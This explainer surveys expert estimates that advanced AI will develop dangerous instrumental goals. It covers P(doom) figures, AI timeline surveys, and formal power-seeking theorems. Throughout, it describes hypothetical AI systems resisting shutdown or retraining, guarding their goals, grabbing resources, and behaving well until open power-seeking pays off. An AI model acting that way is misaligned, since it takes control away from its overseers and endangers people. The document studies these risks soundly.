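# Expert estimates of the probability that advanced AI will develop dangerous instrumental goals

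## What the estimates are about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make and carry out long plans might come to seek money, computing power or control that nobody meant them to have, and people might fail to stop them. Over the past fifteen years, researchers, forecasters and specialists in other large risks have estimated the probability of all or part of that outcome. Their estimates differ widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because people use the same name for different questions. Distinguishing those questions requires a few terms.

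### Goals, power and misalignment

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one, but people file because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of most things they do want. A monk and a gambler may share no final goals and still both file. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. Staying in existence is an obvious candidate, since an agent that no longer exists can do little to achieve its goals.

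OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for touching the blocks, but the agents learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) cites this as a rudimentary case of a system discovering that resources are useful.

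Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or one's own operation. Most of it is harmless, such as controlling a block in a game or renting extra servers within a budget, and a system's owners may even welcome it. Power-seeking becomes dangerous when the system's designers did not intend it and its effects are large.

A misaligned system pursues aims its designers did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than like one giving a bad presentation. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has produced an unintended result, but it was still pursuing the aim its designers gave it.

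A system can also be misaligned without seeking power. In another of Carlsmith's examples, designers want a system that runs an electrical grid to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. A capable system seeking power might plan how to defeat the people trying to stop it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident only spreads.

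An AI does not need hatred or consciousness to develop dangerous instrumental goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point at length in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they also caution that the usefulness of power does not mean every capable system must seek it.

The last term, existential catastrophe, covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki split it into three endpoints. In the first, everyone is dead. In the second, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In the third, permanent disempowerment, people may be alive and even prosperous, but they no longer have any real say in where civilisation goes and no realistic way of regaining it. Whether the third belongs with the other two is debatable. Carlsmith thinks it does, but grants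 that anyone who expects the AI systems in charge to build a good future will consider the loss smaller.

### Five separate events

For power-seeking AI to end in existential catastrophe, five things have to happen:

- **A.** Capable planning systems exist by some date.
- **B.** Some of them have goals that give them reason to seek power in unintended ways.
- **C.** They act on those reasons, with large effects.
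- **D.** People fail to correct them.
- **E.** The result is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's six premises cover roughly the same argument but divide it slightly differently. The division is useful because the argument can fail at any step.

A could happen without B if developers learn to build planners whose objectives give them no reason to take power in ways nobody wanted. B could happen without C if a system has a reason to seek power but lacks the opportunity or expects its overseers to catch it. This offers limited reassurance because, as Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years after release only because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk. C could happen without D if a system steals money or seizes infrastructure but people contain it, and companies then recall products and governments write laws. D could happen without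 E if people shared power with systems they could not remove but kept enough of it to steer their own future.

Evidence about one link is therefore of little use in judging the others. Sienicki and Sienicki stress this point for catastrophe scenarios in general, and it applies here too. A laboratory test in which a model resists shutdown is relevant to B and perhaps to C, but it gives almost no information about whether governments and companies would contain a far more capable system outside the laboratory.

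A window of 30 to 40 years leaves time for the systems to be built, and many of today's readers will live to see the outcome. Carlsmith gives the second reason for his longer window, the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. The year 2100 is a round date within the lifetime of children born now, and it lets forecasters compare AI with other risks over the same period.

### What kind of number this is

The figures are credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because there is no track record from which to calculate how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe. *What is "p(doom)"?*, a short explainer, compares them with a spectator's hunch that a team has a 20% chance of winning. The spectator can hold that view even if the two teams have never met. A 20% chance is the same as odds of four to one against, so the spectator would consider a bet on the team fair if it won $4 for every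 $1 staked. The explainer also notes that a person's figure may drift from day to day without new information, which is a good reason to ignore small differences.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose someone gives event A an 80% chance, and gives B a conditional probability of 50% if A happens. The chance that both happen is then 40%. Suppose they also give C a 50% chance if A and B happen, D a 25% chance if C happens too, and E an 80% chance if D does as well. The chance that all the events happen falls to 20% with C, 5% with D and 4% with E. If A and B together mean that AI systems have dangerous goals, and all five events together mean catastrophe, this person would put the chance of dangerous goals at 40% and the chance of catastrophe by this route at 4%. A reader who saw the two figures separately would probably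 attribute them to an alarmist and a sceptic, although both follow from the same beliefs.

A group's estimates can be summarized by their median or their mean, and the two can differ widely. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or the sum divided by five, is 20%, four times the median, because of the one very high answer. Answers about AI risk tend to be skewed in this way, so it helps to know which of the two a headline figure is.

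### Which event a figure describes

Most published estimates concern D or E, because catastrophe is what people care about. Very few concern B or C. B is partly about what goes on inside a system, and it is hard to say what observation would settle that. C needs a threshold for "large effects" before anyone can forecast it. Carlsmith, one of the few to estimate C separately, sets the threshold at more than a trillion dollars of total damage. The probability that AI will develop dangerous instrumental goals is a question about B, but the available estimates are nearly always for a later step.

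The figures for D and E do not all describe the same thing either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two figures, from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives a fuller list of estimates that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, made in 2023. The table puts some of these estimates beside Carlsmith's overall estimate.

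| Figure | Whose | What it covers | Nearest event | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10% | Hubinger | human extinction | E, extinction only | the decade from 2026 |
| 25% | Amodei | things going "really, really badly" | E, loosely | none given |
| 22% | Christiano | an AI takeover | D | none given |
| 46% | Christiano | humanity irreversibly spoiling its future | E, by any route | ten years from the arrival of powerful AI |
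| about 5%, later over 10% | Carlsmith | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | E, through the whole chain | by 2070 |

Christiano gave the estimates in his two rows at the same time, and they differ because they cover different outcomes. His 46% is the sum of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying from other causes around the arrival of powerful AI, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for the future being spoiled in some other way, such as permanent dystopia. More than half of the 46% is therefore for outcomes other than AI takeover. He also gives 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover, which implies about a 50% chance of mass death if a takeover happens. Someone could accurately quote 11%, 22% or 46% as "Christiano's estimate".

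Estimates of E often include human misuse. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system that helps a terrorist may be doing just what its user asks, with no unintended goals, so a high estimate based on that worry is not evidence for B.

### "P(doom)"

These figures are informally called P(doom), which is probability notation for "the probability of doom". Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler was writing sceptically about predictions of the end of the world in general, and asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), suggesting attention-seeking as one explanation. AI researchers and LessWrong's readers adopted the term as shorthand. It reached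 the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the dangers of AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that there has never been a standard method for calculating this probability. Each estimate rests on one person's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Axios quotes Hinton's estimate of between 10% and 20% alongside his remark to CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

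The estimates are guesses, and they are not all about the same event. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some meanings of the term: the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die soon after somebody builds AI with general human-level ability, or that we die soon after somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The last two are conditional probabilities, so a person who doubts that such systems are coming soon may give a high number for them and a low one for the first. King recommended naming the event instead of using the term.

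A reader's comment under King's post gives an example of two people talking past each other because they mean different things by P(doom). Alice says hers is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future, though she does not particularly expect AI to kill everyone. Bob thinks she means extinction, so he answers that his is 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. Bob also thinks loss of control is 95% likely, but he accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice leaves believing that he thinks it is unlikely. They agree on almost every prediction but never discuss their actual disagreement, which is whether losing control is acceptable. *Taboo P(doom)* argues that extinction and disempowerment may also call for different remedies. Conflating them can therefore mislead people about what to do as well as how much to worry.

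In September 2026 the term P(doom) reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger supported the warning with the figure of over 10%. Axios wrote that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% P(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison fairly describes how the public understood the number, although Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, while an airline's accident rate is calculated by counting flights.

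## How likely capable planning systems are within 30 to 40 years

Event A, the arrival of capable planning systems, has attracted far more forecasts than the other four events, partly because people want to know when AI will match human workers whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Most of these forecasts give a date by which some milestone has a 50% chance of happening. Estimating risk over the next 30 to 40 years instead requires the probability that the milestone happens before about 2056 to 2066. The milestone also has to be the arrival of a system that plans, and forecasters rarely choose milestones with that in mind.

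### How a timeline survey works

Researchers ask each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, because a single year for human-level AI, such as 2050, doesn't show how confident the person is. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, does this in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to people who have published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs and then averaged the fitted curves.

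The gamma distribution is a standard family of curves for waiting times. It gives no probability to a wait of less than zero, and it has a long tail to allow for a very long wait. Two numbers determine the curve: a shape, and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. When the shape is 3 and the scale is *s* years, the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/s.

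Suppose a respondent gives the milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. A curve with shape 3 and a scale of 9.35 years fits those answers almost exactly, giving 9%, 50% and 90%. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent wasn't asked about, such as 62% within 30 years and 80% within 40, but these depend partly on the choice of curve.

A sceptic who expects everything to take four times as long would give a 9% chance within 40 years and reach 50% only after 100. Averaging the two people's probabilities gives about 45% within 40 years and 50% after about 46 years, well before the 62.5-year midpoint between their own 50% dates. Because the researchers average probabilities rather than years, one extremely distant date can delay the group's date only by a limited amount. Someone who expects a wait of 3,000 years lowers the average for 2060 hardly more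 than someone who expects 300.

### Early polls and the ESPAI dates

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The poll received 170 replies from 549 invitations. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

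The mean answer for the 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. They could also tick "never", and 28 did so for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out, so 2075 is too early as a summary of all respondents' views on the 90% date. The omission affects the 50% date less, because only seven people ticked "never" for it. But the 50% date is weighted toward the participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the replies and had a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050.

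Even so, the poll's respondents were much less sceptical than those who voted at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Müller and Bostrom also report that 41% of the conference voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years.

ESPAI uses a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider whether the machines are feasible rather than whether anyone adopts them. They also answer a separate question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

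| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in just over a year, during which ChatGPT launched.

The two columns are harder to reconcile. If machines can do every task, it is difficult to see which occupation would take another 70 years to automate. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. They suggest a framing effect, in which the wording or format of a question changes the answers, but they also note other differences. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be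 among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about an occupation that is hard to automate made full automation seem further away.

A third set of answers supports the earlier dates. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years to human-level performance, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. AI researchers' estimates for event A still need to be quoted with caution, because the HLMI answers put the even-odds date inside the 30-to-40-year window and the full-automation answers put it half a century beyond.

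### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI's dates also combine answers to two versions of each question. In the fixed-probabilities version, people say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it arrives within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either version. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs on average.

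Their answers nevertheless differed widely. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, or about 2057. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Changing the format in 2023 moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 survey estimates. The shift between surveys was still real, because even the fixed-years group in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 sample, which had expected a wait of 37 years.

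For a single estimate of A, this means the 2047 date is uncertain by about a decade in either direction, not counting any doubts about the respondents' knowledge.

### LEAP's panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel also includes superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments of short-term forecasts. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that is on sale, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

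The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median estimates are a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

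The panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR, the non-profit that maintains the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected by December had already happened. One such surprise is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are late rather than early.

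### The speed-up at Anthropic

Researchers have long discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster, but until recently they had little to measure. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI.

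METR spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought the overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

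The benchmark index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Researchers who work faster also still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish also pointed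 to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The speed-up is probably real, and people still control it. It is much less clear whether it will lead to further speed-ups. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will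 be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full simulation, restricted to runs that matched METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on a short stretch of data from one company. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given an AI-driven speed-up this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group acknowledged that this forecast had failed but had not settled on an explanation.

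Their dates have also moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, the group had put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved the median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These changes matter a great deal when planning for next year but hardly affect an estimate that runs to the 2060s, since all the dates fall decades before the end of that window.

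Others who expect very capable AI soon are a little less sure it will arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

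Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can sustain such an explosion. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI runs the research, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. Erdil doubts that AI could make years of progress with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data, and thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Still, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, earlier than any of the ESPAI dates and well within 30 to 40 years.

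In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because jobs and institutions take time to adapt. This could be true even if capable planning systems were built next year, since a system can make plans even if few firms have adopted it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, from AI that is very good at coding to AI that does research. They disagreed about how long it would take and how explosive the result would be, with academics more doubtful than company researchers. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some of the 25 through personal recommendations.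 The sample therefore probably over-represents people who already took the idea seriously, which makes it better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them.

### Whether the forecast systems would be planners

None of the forecasts estimates the probability of event A itself. Their descriptions of AI systems differ in how strongly they imply agency, meaning that a system carries out its own plans over time instead of only answering when asked.

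| Forecast | Target | Timing | Planning and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | most professions, at a typical human's level | 50% by 2040 | planning for many jobs; agency likely |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | planning, but separate tools might suffice |
| Forecasting Research Institute | nearly all non-physical professional work | about 60% by 2065 | planning; agency for much of the work |
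| Lifland and colleagues | AI research without human researchers | probably 2027 | both |
| Erdil | full automation | 50% by 2040 | both, if it includes management |

ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers "every task", which includes running a company or a military campaign. A machine could hardly do those better than people without making long plans and anticipating how others will respond. HLMI could in principle consist of thousands of specialised programs that each plan only within their own task, but the ones running companies or campaigns would still need these abilities. Carlsmith calls a system that combines advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system. HLMI would almost certainly make such systems possible, though nobody would have to build one. The Superhuman AI Researcher has to be an agent, because a company that had dismissed its researchers would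 need AI that chooses experiments, runs them and decides what to try next.

A could also happen well before these milestones. An AI that can't wire a house, or that costs ten times as much as a human worker, might still be able to plan a break-in at a data centre. LEAP's definition excludes systems that are too expensive or not on sale, which could leave out the most relevant ones. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more and more of their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased. Dates for HLMI or AGI are therefore probably later than the right date for A.

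### The effect on the total

LEAP's panel alone would suggest a probability of about 60% for AGI by 2065. The probability for A should be higher, because A requires less than AGI and because the panel answered before METR's report. Erdil gives even odds of full automation by 2040, and the window extends another 16 to 26 years beyond that, which allows for slower progress. A probability above 90% for A by the mid-2060s seems reasonable, although none of these forecasters answered that exact question.

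Most of the forecasts assume that no war, disaster or deliberate halt will interrupt AI development. That assumption matters much more for a forecast about 2027 than for one about 2066. A halt would prevent capable planning systems from arriving within 30 to 40 years only if it lasted for decades and covered every country able to build them.

Once A is close to certain, further evidence for it can add little to the estimate of catastrophe. The illustrative person in the previous section gave A an 80% chance and reached a total of 4%. Raising A to 100% would bring the total to 5%, while leaving A at 80% and doubling the 25% chance that people fail to correct the systems would bring it to 8%. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible to build by 2070, so certainty on that point would raise his overall estimate by only about half if the other steps stayed the same.

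The later probabilities might change, because each assumes that the systems have arrived and may depend on when they do. AI that arrives in 2027 would leave developers much less time to learn how to control its goals, and governments less time to prepare, than AI that arrives in 2055. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher by 2027. A forecaster who moves the expected date from 2050 to 2028 may therefore have good reason to raise the estimate of catastrophe sharply, but nearly all of the increase should come from raising B and D.

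## Why such systems might acquire dangerous instrumental goals

If capable planning systems are very likely by the mid-2060s, the size of the risk depends largely on what those systems will try to do. Event B is that some of them have goals that give them reason to seek power in ways nobody intended. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about B long before anyone could build such a system. They ask what a planner would find useful whatever its final goal, and they disagree about how far the answer applies to the systems people will actually train.

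### The argument in steps

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Combined, their argument runs roughly as follows:

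1. A system can be very good at planning and have almost any final goal, even one as odd as calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. If its goal extends into the future, the system can do more for it by still running then. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown.
3. A system that wants digits of pi can predict that it will calculate fewer of them if engineers give it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change.
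4. More computing power, energy and money would let it calculate more digits.
5. People control most of those resources, and they can also switch the system off or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to take that control away from them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system with plenty of that skill could know exactly what people value without valuing it itself, so this argument doesn't require the system to misunderstand people.

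An AI with a modest goal may still have a reason to gather resources. If its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use extra resources to count them repeatedly. Each count adds less certainty than the one before, but if counting has no downside and no other action would serve the goal better, the system has no reason to stop.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. A system might change its own goals on purpose, for example to become a partner whose promises others can trust. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some copy keeps the goal. And a system that can't easily gather resources, or that has equally powerful competitors, may use more resources expanding than it gains. The argument is therefore strongest for a system with no serious rivals.

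A common objection is that people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith replies that the argument relies on power being useful, not on a comparison with people. But he takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to create systems that don't seek power, and may not find it very hard. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for the same possibility.

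### Power as a quantity

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with rules for how each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that maximizes reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience, with reward that arrives one step later counting γ times as much.

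Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. The power that a state gives the agent is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average covers many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, since it can no longer change that. The factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. POWER is thus the reward per step that an agent in this state could get from now on if it acted perfectly, averaged over the goals it might have.

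Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 0.5, the average of a single random reward. An agent that can choose among three states and stay in the one with the highest reward has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

### A toy case

A robot can shut down, or it can stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It weighs future reward so heavily that only its end state matters. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

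The proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If there are four states, one of them shutdown, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest reward on shutdown, and the other 18 favour staying on. In general, they prove that if one action leads to everything another does, apart from a relabelling of the states, and also to something more, then more arrangements favour the action with more options. Shutdown is usually favoured by fewer arrangements because it leads nowhere else. If a game kept Pac-Man's maze and ghosts but could have any scoring rule, most rules would still make it optimal to avoid immediate death.

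Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has limits. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and it counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones. The theorem is about keeping options open, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### From possible goals to trained systems

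Real systems are not perfect optimisers, and developers don't choose the systems' goals at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses the first point by showing that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality. It is enough for a decision-making procedure to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings, such as its rewards, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many AI training methods fit that description.

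*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers how training shapes goals. It starts with CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had both fitted everything that happened in training. Krakovna and Kramar use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the goals that would have made the agent's training behaviour optimal.

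They then put the trained agent in a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training, and offer it the chance to shut down. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice for a patient agent, it must reward shutdown more than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states produces a new goal that makes staying on the better choice. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because neither state appeared in training. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour staying on, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour staying on. With three such states, that is again three-quarters.

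Krakovna and Kramar's theorem shows that good behaviour in training can't rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown. To conclude that a trained agent will probably have such a goal, they have to assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with that behaviour. CoinRun suggests otherwise, because the agent's unintended goal was similar to the intended one, whereas a goal picked at random would have given unfamiliar states arbitrary values. Trained systems probably extend what they have learned to new situations, and the theorem doesn't show how often they extend it badly.

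Training could also favour dangerous goals, in which case counting compatible goals could understate the danger. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high reward in training, and the reward would reinforce the goals that motivated the good behaviour. How strong this effect would be is an empirical question.

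### Useful to have, but perhaps not worth pursuing

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, since doing so would delay the milk.

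Suppose again that each reward in the toy case is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If resisting shutdown carries a penalty of 0.25, the share of reward functions for which it is worthwhile falls from three-quarters to about half. With a penalty of 0.5, the share falls to about 27%. Overseers can therefore make resistance worthwhile less often by increasing the penalty, without changing the robot's goals.

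Gallow then grants that an AI's desires might be a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such desires would be equally likely to favour either act, because every set of desires that favours one has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. Gallow also allows for agents that care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For example, an AI that values calculating pi might prefer not to pause its calculations to conquer the world, even if conquest would let it calculate more digits later.

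Gallow does find some biases, though. With three or more acts to choose from, an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. When choices come in sequence, it also leans towards acts that allow more choices later, and often towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and end up with a fixed prize. If it values the three outcomes independently and in the same random way, there is a two-thirds chance that the one it values most is among the two it can reach by keeping its desires.

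*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this bias. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent has. That may be right, but a forecast depends more on whether a real system would judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. A system that did so would usually have a reason to resist the change.

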